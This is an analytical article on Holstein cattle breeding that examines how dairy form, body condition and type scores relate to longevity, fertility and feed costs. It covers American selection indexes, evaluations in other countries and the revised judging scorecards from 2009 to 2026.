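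Body condition seems to have a small favourable link with survival. Sdiri, Ben Souf and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds*, cite Czech genetic correlations of 0.14 to 0.19, so fatter cows lasted slightly longer. Another Czech analysis, *Conformation traits, milk yield, and other traits in Czech Holstein cows*, found that body condition was among the most important traits for both lifetime milk and number of lactations. But its link with survival looks weaker than its links with fertility and metabolic disease, probably because many reasons for culling have nothing to do with fat.

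Since these parts work in different directions, a final score can predict survival and still contain something harmful. Take a score made of only two sections, with weights of 40 for the udder and 20 for sharpness, as on the 1994 card. Suppose the udder mark has a correlation of 0.30 with length of life and the sharpness mark one of −0.25, and that the two marks vary equally and independently. The correlation of the combined score with length of life is then:

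(40 × 0.30 − 20 × 0.25) / √(40² + 20²) = 0.16

High-scoring cows would last longer in the herd, and the breed association could truthfully say so. But a third of the points would go to cows that leave early, and the udder score alone would predict survival almost twice as well as the total score.

The effects of individual traits are harder to separate in real cows because the trait scores are correlated. In the Serbian data, angularity had a genetic correlation of 0.71 with rear udder height, so a breeder who selects for high rear udders will tend to get sharper cows too. Sharp cows may therefore seem long-lived partly because of their udders. The Hungarian researchers reduced this problem by comparing cows with similar rear udders, and in their data angularity looked harmful.

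### The bulls on sale in 2026

The Swiss finding that high-scoring cows last longer contrasts sharply with the latest American figures. In *About the Holstein Conformation Composite (HCC)* (2026), Graham and Bewley, who work for Holstein Association USA, reported how PTAT, the genetic evaluation for final score, relates to other evaluations. They used the April 2026 evaluations of 4,375 bulls whose semen was available to farmers. The document introduces an alternative to PTAT, so it is meant partly to show PTAT's limits.

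| Evaluation | Correlation with PTAT |
|---|---|
| Livability | −0.55 |
| Net Merit, the Department of Agriculture's profit index | −0.43 |
| Productive life | −0.42 |
| Cow conception rate | −0.35 |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | −0.29 |
| Milk yield | −0.11 |

Bulls that sired high-scoring daughters therefore tended to sire daughters that left the herd sooner, died on the farm more often and conceived less easily. The rows are not independent evidence, however, because Net Merit includes longevity and fertility, and a cow that dies on the farm also has a shorter productive life.

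Graham and Bewley say low to negative correlations are to be expected because PTAT is based on final score alone, "with no direct emphasis on longevity". This explains a low correlation better than a negative one. If survival just isn't counted in the final score, the correlation between the two should be close to zero. For it to be −0.55, either high-scoring daughters must have something that shortens their lives, or semen companies must have chosen the bulls in a way that created the correlation.

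The companies' choice of bulls could have a large effect on the correlation. Suppose PTAT and productive life were unrelated in the breed, and companies kept the half of young bulls with the highest combined score, weighting the two traits equally. A bull that scored poorly on one trait would then be kept only if he scored well on the other. Among the bulls they kept, the correlation would be about −0.47, slightly stronger than the actual figure for productive life. Real companies select on many more traits, and some of their customers want show cows while others want profit, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

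The figures also do not isolate the effect of dairy form. PTAT has a correlation of 0.85 with the association's udder composite, 0.65 with its feet and legs composite, and 0.65 with the body weight composite, which predicts cow weight from linear traits. High-PTAT bulls therefore sire heavier daughters on average, and size may explain more of the early deaths than sharpness does. The negative correlations with survival are striking because PTAT closely follows udder traits that usually favour survival.

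The livability figure is the hardest to attribute to owners' preferences, because an owner can decide whether to sell a healthy cow but has much less control over whether she dies. Some bias is still possible, since an owner may keep a prize cow until she dies on the farm, whereas a commercial farmer would have sent her to slaughter.

The correlation matters to a farmer buying semen from this list, whatever its cause. On average, a bull one standard deviation above the list's mean for PTAT is 0.42 standard deviations below its mean for productive life. Some bulls score well on both, and the farmer can find them by checking productive life and livability directly, which is safer than assuming that a high type score means the daughters will last.

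## American selection indexes: dairy form penalized, then rewarded through body weight

Farmers choosing bulls must weigh milk, longevity, fertility and health against one another. Selection indexes do this with a formula that weights many traits and adds them into a single score for ranking bulls. Holstein Association USA publishes the Total Performance Index (TPI), and USDA publishes Net Merit, which predicts how many more dollars of lifetime profit a bull's average daughter will earn than the breed's base cows.

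Before 2000, according to USDA, breed associations' indexes included type but not health, and Net Merit did the reverse. Both kinds of index now include type and health, and both have affected dairy form.

### The −1 per cent in TPI

TPI once penalized dairy form directly. Alta Genetics (2017), a semen company, listed the index's weights before and after the August 2017 revision, and dairy form was weighted at −1 per cent in both. It is unclear when the association introduced the penalty. Dairy Herd Management's *Holstein Association USA Updates Total Performance Index* describes the January 2010 revision, which raised the share for health and fertility from 27 to 33 per cent and aimed to slow the growth in body size, but it does not mention dairy form. The negative weight is consistent with what Dechow and colleagues advised in 2004.

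Cows still earned marks for sharpness on the association's scorecard, and those marks also affected TPI, which put 8 per cent of its weight on PTAT, the genetic evaluation for final score. Dairy form therefore lowered a bull's TPI directly but raised it through his daughters' final scores. The genetic correlation between dairy form and final score was 0.34 in Dechow's data, so the indirect reward was 2.7 (8 × 0.34), nearly three times the direct penalty.

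The same multiplication for other traits gives a rough idea of how selection on TPI affected dairy form. The correlation with milk yield, 0.40, comes from the Holstein Foundation's student workbook *Understanding Genetics and the Sire Summaries* (2010), which says that selecting for milk will generally "improve" dairy form. The table assumes that fat and protein have the same correlation, and that the fertility index mirrors days open.

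| Trait in TPI, August 2017 | Weight | Genetic correlation with dairy form | Weight × correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and protein | 38 | 0.40 | +15.2 |
| PTAT | 8 | 0.34 | +2.7 |
| Fertility index | 13 | −0.48 | −6.2 |
| Productive life | 4 | −0.25 | −1.0 |
| Dairy form | −1 | 1.00 | −1.0 |

The total is +9.7, and without the penalty it would have been +10.7. Selection on TPI should therefore have made cows sharper, and the penalty removed only about a tenth of the effect. The weight on fertility did six times as much to limit sharpness as the weight on dairy form. The table leaves out the udder, feet and legs, and several smaller traits, but the top-ranked bulls fit its result. Lawlor (2017), in *Total Performance Index® (TPI)*, compared the 100 highest-ranking proven bulls under the old and new formulas. They averaged between +0.95 and +0.97 for dairy form under both, almost one standard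 deviation above the breed average.

In April 2020 Holstein Association USA dropped the penalty on dairy form from its TPI formula. The Bullvine, an online magazine for dairy breeders, reports in *Holstein Association USA Adjusts TPI® Formula* (2020) that 1 per cent of the weight moved from dairy form to productive life. Alta Genetics (2020) explained the change as a shift from conformation to health, saying that all producers want healthy, trouble-free cows. Semex's *Understanding US Proofs* shows that PTAT kept its 8 per cent weight.

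The association had removed a penalty on dairy form, although calling the change a shift from conformation to health makes it sound like a smaller reward for looks. It could still defend replacing that penalty with weight on productive life, because a point against dairy form favours productive life only a quarter as much as a point on productive life itself. Even fertility gains slightly, since productive life has a genetic correlation of 0.64 with daughter pregnancy rate, compared with 0.48 between low dairy form and fewer days open. Body condition probably loses, because it is much more closely linked to dairy form than to productive life.

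### Predicting a cow's weight from her shape

By 2020 dairy form also affected TPI through the cost of feed. A heavy cow eats more than a light one just to maintain her body. Few farms weigh their cows, so the association predicts weight from linear traits. Its earlier formula, the body size composite, used stature, strength, body depth and rump width, but not dairy form.

In 2016 the association revised the formula using 1,920 cows at seven American sites, where researchers had recorded weekly body weights and feed intake. Dutch researchers ran a similar study on 1,665 cows. The Bullvine gives the new formula, in which each trait is a standardized transmitting ability:

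composite = 0.23 × stature + 0.72 × strength + 0.08 × body depth + 0.17 × rump width − 0.47 × dairy form

Dairy form has a minus sign because an angular cow carries less fat and weighs less than a rounder cow with the same frame. Leaving it out would overestimate the weight of angular cows and underestimate that of fleshy ones. The new formula predicted weight better than the old one. One unit of the old composite corresponded to 24 pounds of body weight, and one unit of the new composite corresponded to 40. The association renamed it the body weight composite (BWC) in August 2017 to make clear that it predicted weight.

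Predicted weight affects breeding once an index subtracts money for it. This causes a problem because a bull can then rank higher by siring either smaller daughters or thinner ones.

In 2016, TPI's feed efficiency index already subtracted $12.40 for each unit of the body weight composite, so one extra unit of dairy form added 0.47 × $12.40, or $5.83, to a bull's feed efficiency. From 2016 to 2020, TPI penalized dairy form directly but also rewarded it through final score and predicted weight. The direct penalty has since been dropped, while both rewards remain. Holstein Association USA's *TPI Formula* (2025) still counts the composite in its feed efficiency index, as part of a trait called Feed Saved.

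### The charge for weight in Net Merit

Net Merit began penalizing body size in 2000 and adopted the new composite in April 2017. *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit* (VanRaden, 2017) lists the penalty that year as $20 per unit. By 2025 the penalty had risen to $57, and the composite's share of the index had grown from about 6 per cent to 11 per cent.

USDA calculates the $57 mostly from feed. For each unit of the composite, a cow needs about 160 more pounds of dry feed per lactation, after small allowances for items such as housing, the cost of growing a larger heifer and the beef value of a heavier cow. At 13 cents a pound over an average of 2.7 lactations, that comes to $56 or $57. The feed figure may be too low, because USDA also states that a cow needs 5.5 pounds of feed per lactation for each pound she weighs, and that a unit of the composite is 35 pounds. That would make 193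 pounds of feed and a charge of about $67.

USDA (2021) gives dairy form a weight of −0.47 for Holsteins and −0.35 for Jerseys and Brown Swiss. In February 2025 USDA moved these weights to a separate document, and CDCB (2025) announced a revision to the documentation of the individual traits. The following calculation uses the 2021 weight for Holsteins, which may have changed since. It shows how a bull's evaluation changes when one trait rises by one unit and everything else stays the same.

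| One unit more of | Predicted weight of daughters | Net Merit |
|---|---|---|
| Stature | +8 pounds | −$13 |
| Strength | +25 pounds | −$41 |
| Body depth | +3 pounds | −$5 |
| Rump width | +6 pounds | −$10 |
| Dairy form | −16 pounds | +$27 |

A bull whose daughters are one unit sharper gains $27 in Net Merit. This is small compared with the $1,171 that USDA calculates for an example bull, but large compared with the value the index gives to fertility. Net Merit adds $6 for each point of daughter pregnancy rate, so $27 offsets a loss of 4.5 points, or 18 extra days open at the four days per point given in USDA (2005). In practice, a bull whose daughters were that slow to conceive would also lose money for conception rate and productive life.

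A higher dairy form score lowers the body weight composite, and a lower composite raises Net Merit. University of Kentucky's *2021 net merit genetic index includes additional traits* (2021), an advisory article for farmers, gets this backwards when it says that dairy form is included to "penalize" cows that are too thin.

The penalty for strength affects body condition even more. On the scorecard, the marks thin cows lost for weakness tended to offset those they gained for sharpness, but in the composite both traits favor thinner cows. A bull gains $27 for each additional unit of dairy form and $41 for each unit less strength, and either change is associated with a loss of nearly 2 points of body condition on the 50-point scale.

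Dechow's genetic correlations with body condition were 0.69 for strength and −0.72 for dairy form. Counting only these two traits, and dividing by the composite's standard deviation of 1.1, the composite's correlation with body condition is roughly (0.72 × 0.69 + 0.47 × 0.72) / 1.1, or about 0.76. Including stature, body depth and rump width would change this somewhat, but a breeder who selected only for a low composite would still make cows thinner, whereas selecting only for final score would have left their condition almost unchanged.

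The USDA economists' formula favours the thin cows that judges prefer, even if nobody at USDA admires angular cows. Fat adds weight, and heavier cows cost more to feed, which was also Washburn's objection to surplus flesh.

Breeders could make cows lighter without making them thinner by selecting for shorter cows. Reducing stature by two units lowers the body weight composite by 0.46, almost exactly as much as increasing dairy form by one unit. Net Merit gives the same credit for both changes, so a breeder who looks only at the total cannot tell whether a bull is likely to sire shorter cows or thinner ones.

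### Whether sharper cows save feed

The case for penalizing body weight is strong. USDA estimates that feed takes up 58 per cent of the income from milk, including 19 percentage points for maintenance. For years breeders favoured large cows, whose records showed their extra milk but not their extra feed. Lighter cows do not seem to be less fertile or to die sooner. VanRaden found that the body weight composite had genetic correlations of about −0.05 with daughter pregnancy rate, −0.10 with productive life and −0.14 with livability, so lighter cows lasted slightly longer, if anything. This is probably partly because the composite mixes size with fat, and a small frame may help a cow survive while thinness hurts her.

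The part of the saving credited to dairy form is less certain. *Dry matter intake in US Holstein cows* (2024) used 8,513 lactations of 6,621 cows to test how well each of the five traits in the composite predicted weight and feed intake. Strength was the best predictor of both, and the other four, including dairy form, were less useful, especially for feed. This is possibly because fat takes less feed to maintain than the same weight of muscle and organs, so losing fat lowers a cow's weight more than her feed intake. A cow may also look angular because she is giving more milk, which takes more feed.

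Net Merit has a partial safeguard against this mistake. Since 2021 it has included residual feed intake, the difference between what a cow eats and what researchers expect her to eat given her weight and milk production. One unit of dairy form implies a saving of 0.47 × 160, or 75, pounds of feed per lactation. If the more angular daughters actually ate no less, their residual feed intake would be 75 pounds higher, and at 35 cents a pound their sire would lose $26, almost the whole reward.

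However, researchers have intake records for only about 8,000 cows. USDA's example bull has a reliability of 20 per cent for residual feed intake, compared with 95 per cent for the composite. At 20 per cent reliability, an evaluation would show, on average, only about a fifth of the true difference. The bull would lose about $5 for feed his daughters did not save and keep the other $22.

### Whether selection for health and fertility makes up for it

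The best defence of the indirect reward is that Net Merit also counts health, fertility and survival directly. If angular cows conceive late, their sires' Net Merit should be lower. The table compares USDA's projections of how much the whole index will change Holsteins in ten years with VanRaden's projections for the 2017 version.

| Trait | Change per decade, 2017 index | Change per decade, 2025 index |
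|---|---|---|
| Fat | +106 pounds | +137 pounds |
| Protein | +68 pounds | +71 pounds |
| Productive life | +13 months | +7.7 months |
| Livability | +7.4 points | +3.9 points |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | +5.2 points | −0.2 points |
| Cow conception rate | +8.4 points | +2.2 points |
| Body weight composite | −1.35 units | −2.3 units |

USDA also projects that resistance to disease will improve by 2035, by 1.9 percentage points for mastitis, 1.7 for metritis (an infection of the womb after calving), 1.0 for ketosis and 0.7 for displaced abomasum. Thinness and sharpness are most clearly linked genetically to metabolic illnesses such as ketosis, so the projected gains suggest that direct selection against disease can outweigh the reward for sharpness.

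The projection for fertility is less reassuring. Daughter pregnancy rate is projected to fall by 0.2 points, which adds less than one day open. That is trivial compared with the average rise of about nine days per decade between 1960 and 2000, but the 2017 version of the index was projected to reduce days open by about 21. Some of the difference comes from the method, since VanRaden used proven bulls born between 2007 and 2011, and USDA used young females born in 2023.

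CDCB's *National dairy genetic index update base change set for April 2025* shows the weight on daughter pregnancy rate falling from 4.1 to 2.1 per cent of the index, while the weight on cow conception rate rose from 1.0 to 1.8. In 2021 USDA added 20 cents for each extra day open, to cover health costs that go with poor fertility and that no other trait measured. The 2025 calculation no longer includes this amount.

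These projections cover the whole index, so they don't isolate dairy form. Correlations from earlier American studies allow an estimate of how much a typical sharp bull loses on the traits that sharpness tends to harm. The calculation below is for a bull one unit above average for dairy form and uses VanRaden's standard deviations and the 2025 dollar values.

- For daughter pregnancy rate, he loses 0.48 × 2.3 × $6, or about $7.
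- For cow conception rate, if its correlation with dairy form is the same, he loses 0.48 × 2.8 × $4.30, or about $6.
- For productive life, he loses 0.25 × 2.4 × $30, or $18.

The total is about $30, slightly more than the $27 he gains from the composite. The figure for productive life may be too high, because the evaluation now gives some credit for milking beyond 305 days. With the weaker correlation of −0.12 that Tsuruta and colleagues reported for a 500-day limit, the total falls to $21. Deductions for disease would add a few dollars.

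Direct selection for fertility and longevity therefore roughly cancels the indirect reward for sharpness. Without that reward, a typical sharp bull's Net Merit would have been $21 to $30 lower because of his daughters' fertility and longevity, giving breeders a reason to avoid him. Instead, Net Merit is nearly the same for bulls with sharp or round daughters that give the same milk. Sharp cows tend to give more, so selection on the index probably still makes Holsteins sharper. The deductions for fertility and longevity also depend on evaluations that are less reliable than the composite, particularly in young bulls with no daughters in milk.

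The reward is easier to defend for a bull whose daughters are angular but have proved fertile and long-lived. He has no deductions to offset, and if his daughters do eat less, the $27 is real profit for the farmer. Penalizing him for his daughters' looks would repeat the judges' mistake of relying on appearance when better records exist.

This defence works only for problems that Net Merit measures. Net Merit's six health traits do not include lameness, although the Danish records suggest that sharp cows have more foot and leg disease. The nearest substitute is a composite score for feet and legs, worth $3 a unit, and USDA expects that score to fall by a third of a unit per decade. USDA also states that Net Merit gives no monetary value to animal welfare, so the index leaves out any harm from thinness that does not reduce a cow's milk, fertility or lifespan.

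The index does not include body condition. The projected fall of 2.3 units in the body weight composite would make cows about 80 pounds lighter in ten years. That fall is about one genetic standard deviation, so given the composite's correlation of 0.76 with body condition, it would lower body condition by about 2 points on the 50-point scale. Selection for fertility should reduce that loss, and selection for milk should add to it. American classifiers record body condition only as a research trait, so breeders cannot easily check the result.

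## Countries that score body condition itself

Several countries publish evaluations of bulls for body condition, so their breeders can check whether a bull sires thin daughters. Interbull, a service in Sweden that makes bull evaluations from different countries comparable, first evaluated the trait in 2009, with 11 countries taking part. Some did not evaluate body condition and submitted evaluations of a related trait, such as angularity, instead.

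### Italy: angularity as a stand-in for fat

Italy was one of the countries that sent angularity data. The Italian Holstein association began scoring body condition in 2007 but still had no official national evaluation for it in early 2013, according to Battagin's *National and international genetic evaluations for body condition score and related traits* (2013).

Angularity was a poor substitute for body condition score. Using scores from first-lactation cows, Battagin, Sartori and colleagues (2013) found a genetic correlation of −0.612 between the two traits (*Genetic parameters for body condition score, locomotion, angularity, and production traits*). Even a perfect evaluation for angularity would therefore predict body condition with a reliability of only 0.37 (0.612²). Body condition had a low heritability of 0.114, but by the formula Dechow and colleagues used, a bull needs only about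 20 daughters scored for condition to reach the same reliability.

Angularity also became a worse substitute for body condition after its definition changed in 2009, because the correlation between the two weakened. When Battagin tested direct body condition scores in the Interbull evaluation, Italian results agreed better with those of other countries, and more Italian bulls reached the top of foreign rankings.

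The association kept angularity as a separate trait. It had cut the weight on production in its national index from 80 to 60 per cent in 2002 and to 49 per cent in 2009, when it also gave fertility a weight of 10 per cent. Body condition was still not in the index in 2013, and Battagin and colleagues wanted to know how it correlated with the other traits in use before anyone added it.

In their results, angularity had a genetic correlation of 0.650 with the locomotion score, so angular cows appeared to walk better, whereas Danish records linked angularity to more foot and leg disease. The disease records are probably the better guide to lameness, because the locomotion score had a heritability of only 0.049 and a classifier sees each cow walk for only a few moments.

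Italian breeders could have held body condition constant and given up little milk. The genetic correlation between condition and milk yield was −0.386, so if both evaluations were accurate, breeders would still have got √(1 − 0.386²), or 92 per cent, of the milk they could gain by ignoring condition.

### A French breeding experiment

French researchers have bred cows for high and low body condition at the same genetic level for milk. At the Le Pin research farm in Normandy, they chose bulls at least one genetic standard deviation above or below average for condition. They mated unselected cows to ten bulls of each kind and transferred the embryos to recipient cows. They then mated the daughters to bulls from the same group as their sires, to widen the difference in condition.

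Lefebvre, Faverdin and colleagues (2023), in *Association between body condition genomic values and feed intake, milk production*, combined 169 of these cows with 266 from two other experimental farms. Each cow had a genomic value for body condition, predicted from her DNA by the national evaluation, for which classifiers score each cow once, in her first lactation. The evaluation did not use the experimental cows' own scores, so the study was a fair test of the prediction.

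The table compares the 63 cows whose genomic values were at least one standard deviation above average with the 29 whose values were at least one standard deviation below.

| Measure | Highest group compared with lowest |
|---|---|
| Body condition (5-point scale) | +0.4 points after calving, +0.8 in mid-lactation |
| Body weight | +40 kg, rising to +65 kg |
| Milk, days 5 to 250 | −232 kg (about 3 per cent) |
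| Dry feed, days 5 to 250 | +14 kg (about 0.25 per cent) |

The prediction worked in both first and later lactations. The gap in condition doubled because cows with low values lost more fat after calving. Cows with high values also ate up to 1.2 kg more dry feed a day in early lactation, when the energy shortage is greatest, but this difference had disappeared by day 100.

In Net Merit's deduction for body weight, USDA allows about 4.6 pounds of dry feed per lactation for each pound a cow weighs. At that rate, a cow 50 kg heavier should eat about 185 kg more over the 245 days of the French study. The fatter cows ate only 14 kg more, but they also gave less milk, which would have saved roughly 105 kg of feed at 0.45 kg per kilogram of milk. Adding that back gives about 120 kg, two-thirds of the USDA prediction. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Net Merit penalizes bulls too heavily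 when their daughters weigh more because they are fatter.

The study measured feed, milk and weight, but not pregnancies or illness. It is good evidence that breeders can change body condition with a small loss of milk, but it can't show that the fatter cows were healthier.

### Too thin and too fat

Breeders can't just aim for the fattest cows, because those are also prone to disease. *Body condition score dynamics from dry-off to calving* (2023) divided cows into quarters by their condition at dry-off, when the farmer stops milking them before the next calf. The three thinner quarters had 21 to 25 per cent lower odds of disease in early lactation than the fattest. Cows that lost the most condition between dry-off and calving had about a third higher odds of disease than cows that gained condition. Condition at calving had no clear link with disease.

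A fat cow has more fat to burn after calving and tends to burn more of it. In the research that Lefebvre and colleagues review, fat cows had more ketosis, displaced abomasum and milk fever (a shortage of calcium in the blood), while thin cows had more uterine disease and started cycling later. Penn State Extension's *Body condition scoring as a tool for dairy herd management* warns that heifers that are too fat are hard to breed, have difficult calvings and give less milk.

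This makes body condition awkward to put in a selection index, which usually pays a fixed amount for each extra point of a trait. A trait with a best value needs a payment that shrinks as cows approach it. Frazer, in *Genetic components of body condition score and locomotion in Holstein-Friesian dairy cows*, describes a study of more than 300,000 cows that used a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 as the optimum. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the distance from 5:

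harm = c × (score − 5)²

Here c is the harm done by being one point away from the optimum, which is 5. Moving a cow from 3 to 4 reduces the harm by 3c, and moving her from 4 to 5 reduces it by c. Moving her from 5 to 6 increases it by c. A fixed credit for each point is reasonable while most cows are too thin, but the people who run the index have to reduce it as the breed improves.

However, breeding cows too fat may be less dangerous than the disease figures suggest. Those figures compare cows whose condition depends largely on how farmers fed them, whereas cows with an inherited tendency to be fat lost less condition after calving, both in Dechow's herd records and in the French experiment. Inherited fatness must also become harmful at some point, but these studies don't show where. Lefebvre and colleagues recommended an intermediate target or selecting for smaller changes in condition.

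### What a single score misses

Two cows can have the same score after losing very different amounts of condition. One might calve at 3.5 and fall to 2.5 by day 70, while another calves at 2.75 and falls to the same level. A classifier who visits on day 70 would give both 2.5, although the first has lost four times as much condition. Koeck (2022) cites research linking severe losses to fewer pregnancies at first insemination and more lost pregnancies.

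Breeding directly against loss of condition is difficult. Most heritability estimates that Koeck gives for body condition lie between 0.20 and 0.50, but those for change in condition are only 0.01 to 0.10. This is mostly because subtracting one score from another cancels most of the inherited variation. Suppose each score has a variance of 1, of which 0.25 is inherited, and two scores of the same cow have a genetic correlation of 0.9. The inherited variance of the difference is 2 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.05. If the effects of feeding, chance and scoring error are unrelated at the two visits, they add 2 × 0.75, or 1.5, so the heritability of the change is 0.05 / 1.55, or about 0.03. A bull would then need about 120 daughters, each scored twice, for a reliability of 0.5, compared with 15 daughters scored once for condition itself.

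DairyNZ (2024), the New Zealand dairy industry's research body, says that genetics largely regulates how cows lose condition in the first 50 to 100 days after calving. This can be true even if the measured heritability is low. Genes may cause all dairy cows to lose fat in this period, whatever the farmer feeds them, and two visual scores are too crude to show which cows inherit a tendency to lose more.

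Measuring how much condition a cow loses takes several scores, all on the same standard, and people find it hard to score consistently. The three French farms averaged 2.0, 2.3 and 2.7 for condition, and Lefebvre and colleagues thought the scorers probably differed more than the cows did. The French genomic value partly avoids this problem, since it predicted some of the loss from single scores.

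### Cameras, and the American position

Cameras can score every cow each time she leaves the milking parlour. Bovine Veterinarian's *The Eye in the Sky* describes systems in which 3D sensors measure the shape of her back end and the spring of her ribs, and software converts this into a score. Jeffrey Bewley, who leads Holstein Association USA's camera project and so has an interest in the technology, says such cameras detect a fall in condition two to three weeks before a person would. But he also warns that software trained on clean cows at universities often fails in a dirty, shadowy barn. A camera that uses the ribs to judge fat could also mix up rib shape and fatness, as classifiers do.

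Frequent scores have already been useful in research. Frizza, Trevisi and Cattaneo (2026), in *Exploratory analysis of associations between postpartum body condition changes*, used a 3D camera to track cows' body condition after calving and tested their milk for progesterone. Cows that lost more condition in the first 28 days resumed cycling later. Those that lost the least were more likely to be pregnant by day 200, but they gave 3 to 4 kg less milk a day. That is a much larger difference than in the French study, probably because some of these cows were low yielders and lost little fat for that reason.

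The American association's system uses three cameras to measure 26 traits, including body condition and all the linear traits. According to AgriNews' *Building a Better Cow* (2025), the association had installed it at a university and on two commercial dairies and hoped to sell it in 2027 or 2028 as a supplement to classifiers. AgriNews' *GEA sees new potential in dairy breeding as CattleEye data supports genetic* (2026) reports that American geneticists have already studied inherited lameness using camera records from another company, CattleEye, whose cameras also score body condition.

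American breeders still seem to have no official evaluation for body condition. In November 2024 Holstein Association USA still classed it as a research trait, but dairy form as a primary one. Lack of data is unlikely to be the reason, because the association had given researchers condition scores for 119,215 cows by 2004. Dairy Herd Management's *The New Math of Merit* describes a fertility trait added to the national evaluations in August 2026, how quickly cows conceive after first insemination. The association's new conformation composite, which became official the same month, combines 18 traits, none of which is body condition.

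### New Zealand and Britain: condition in the index

Most countries that evaluate body condition leave it out of their main index, according to Lefebvre and colleagues. New Zealand includes it in Breeding Worth, which estimates profit per five tonnes of dry feed. Pryce, Harris and colleagues pointed out that the index counted the value of the extra milk a cow made from her body fat, but not the cost of the feed she later needed to replace that fat.

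They compared two remedies: giving body condition its own value in the index, or adjusting each bull's liveweight evaluation to a constant level of condition. With the adjustment, a bull would gain from siring smaller daughters but not thinner ones. It would also stop the American penalty for body weight from rewarding thinness.

New Zealand took the first course. Scoop's *Body condition score to become a breeding trait* gives the value as $106 for each point of condition from February 2016. The main reason was milk in late lactation, not fertility. Jeremy Bryant, who managed the evaluation, told Farmers Weekly that most of the value came from this period, when farmers have to stop milking thin cows early. The rest came from feed, since a cow that loses condition in spring has to regain it in autumn or winter, when feed costs more. The revision that AbacusBio (2021) set out for 2022 kept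 body condition and the method of valuing it. Rural News Group reported that the evaluation also began to accept several scores per cow in a season instead of one.

In Britain, body condition helps to predict fertility. *Traits and Indexes*, published by the farmers' levy board, AHDB, lists it among the records behind the national Fertility Index, along with calving interval and milk yield. It is also one of the efficiency traits in Britain's three profit indexes, according to AHDB's *Economic Breeding Indexes*. In January 2008, the breed association, Holstein UK, reduced the emphasis on angularity in its own type index, expecting this to slow the increase in angularity but not reverse it.

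### Whether cows have stopped getting thinner

Battagin found that body condition was declining genetically in Holsteins from every country in the Interbull evaluation, including those that scored it directly, so recording the trait was not enough to stop the decline. New Zealand had not yet added body condition to Breeding Worth, and few of the other countries were selecting on it. If a better measure can repair the harm, the decline should stop once a country selects on body condition.

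Australian researchers found small declines in body condition and chest width, and suspected that their national index was responsible because it included liveweight. Their data covered few animals and a short period.

Teagasc's *Genetics of linear type traits* (2023), from Ireland's agricultural research body, reports that Irish Holstein-Friesians became shorter, shallower and less angular over the birth years 2009 to 2018. The top American bulls of 2017 were still siring daughters well above average for dairy form. The Irish trend shows that a national herd can become less angular within a decade, but selection for fertility or smaller cows could have caused it, whether or not cows were also scored for body condition.

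New Zealand offers the best test because the date of the change is known. Bulls chosen under the new index in the 2016 breeding season would have had daughters in milk from about 2019, so several years of scores should now be available to compare with the earlier trend. DairyNZ's *Genetic trends in the national herd* says genetic merit has "improved or held steady" across a range of important traits, which is too general to settle the question. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of body condition before and after 2016 that separates the effect of rewarding condition from the effects of other changes to the index. Stopping the decline in condition might not restore fertility, because in the British calculations selection for milk delayed pregnancy even when condition was held constant.

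## The revised American judging standards of 2009 to 2026

American breeders can't look up whether a bull sires thin daughters, so it matters what judges and classifiers reward. The breed associations have revised their standards several times since 2009. They now give more credit for strength and less for height, but still prefer a sharp cow to a round one.

### From dairy character to dairy strength

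In April 2009 the board of the Purebred Dairy Cattle Association approved a new Unified Scorecard to replace the 1994 version. Halbach, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote that young judges and their coaches no longer knew which scorecard to use, because the breed associations had each developed their own. The board also wanted more emphasis on traits linked to a longer productive life.

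The new card merged dairy character (20 points) and body capacity (10 points) into a single section called dairy strength, worth 25 points. The other sections are frame (15), rear feet and legs (20) and udder (40). Under dairy strength, judges should look mainly for "general openness and angularity while maintaining strength", with a wide chest and well-sprung front ribs. Body condition should be "appropriate for stage of lactation".

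| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Ribs | 8 | Wide apart, flat, deep and slanting to the rear, but also well sprung |
| Chest | 6 | Deep and wide |
| Barrel (the middle of the body) | 4 | Long, deep and wide |
| Thighs | 2 | Lean, flat or curving inwards |
| Neck | 2 | Long and lean |
| Withers | 2 | Sharp, with a prominent chine |
| Skin | 1 | Thin and loose |

The old dairy character section covered ribs, thighs, neck, withers and skin. Together these are now worth 15 points instead of 20, while chest and barrel are worth the same 10 points that body capacity was. In effect, the five extra points for feet and legs came from dairy character. Some of the 8 points for ribs also reward width, since a cow with flat sides no longer meets the description.

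The wording for the neck, withers and thighs hardly changed from 1994. These parts and the skin are worth 7 points, and all tend to look better as a cow loses flesh. Body condition has no points of its own, so each judge must decide how many points a thin cow should lose. A judge could use the phrase about stage of lactation to excuse thinness, because most cows are thin in the third month after calving.

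The association revised the card again, effective March 2025, but did not change the text or points for dairy strength. The Purebred Dairy Cattle Association's *PDCA Announces Changes to Show Ring Code of Ethics, Showmanship Guidelines* (2025) lists the changes as a shorter name for the feet and legs section, equal points for the front and rear of the udder, new breed weights and new pictures of the ideal cow. The 2009 card already gave Holsteins 7 points for each half of the udder. The Bullvine's *The Ultimate Dairy Show Guide for 2026* calls the revision the biggest reset in a decade and presents the preference for open but not frail cows as part of it, although that preference was already 16 years old.

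In the list of faults on its 2025 card, the Purebred Dairy Cattle Association tells judges to mark down a cow that is too fat or too small, by an amount from "slight" to "serious". The list has no entry for a cow that is too thin or too tall. It includes a remark that frailness is undesirable in Brown Swiss, but no such remark for Holsteins.

Some teaching materials do mention a limit. The Government of Alberta's *4-H Judging Manual* warns that "too dairy" cows may be frail, and that beyond some point a cow lacks the strength to produce. Like Washburn in 1919, it doesn't say where that point is.

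Holstein classifiers use their own association's card, on which dairy strength counts for 20 per cent and has almost the same description. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how closely final score followed dairy form before and after the change. By 2026, bulls with a high PTAT sired heavier daughters on average. This could be because classifiers were rewarding substance, or because they preferred tall cows, which are also heavy. The Bullvine reports that show exhibitors still clip Holsteins' hair to emphasise angularity, while they clip Brown Swiss and Ayrshires to show strength and bone.

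### A limit on height

Holstein Association USA has been more specific about height than about sharpness. A tall cow carries her udder further from the ground, where she is less likely to injure it. But stature is highly heritable, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2020) noted that cows on many farms had outgrown stalls that were big enough ten years earlier.

Soon after the 2009 card came out, the association began to penalize two-year-olds taller than 59 inches or shorter than 53, according to The Bullvine's *Holstein Association adjusts classification scorecard*. It also moved 5 per cent of the final score from front end and capacity, which includes height, to feet and legs, raising their share to 20 per cent. Some other countries gave them 35 per cent, but the association did not want to go above 20 because feet and legs are less heritable than other body traits.

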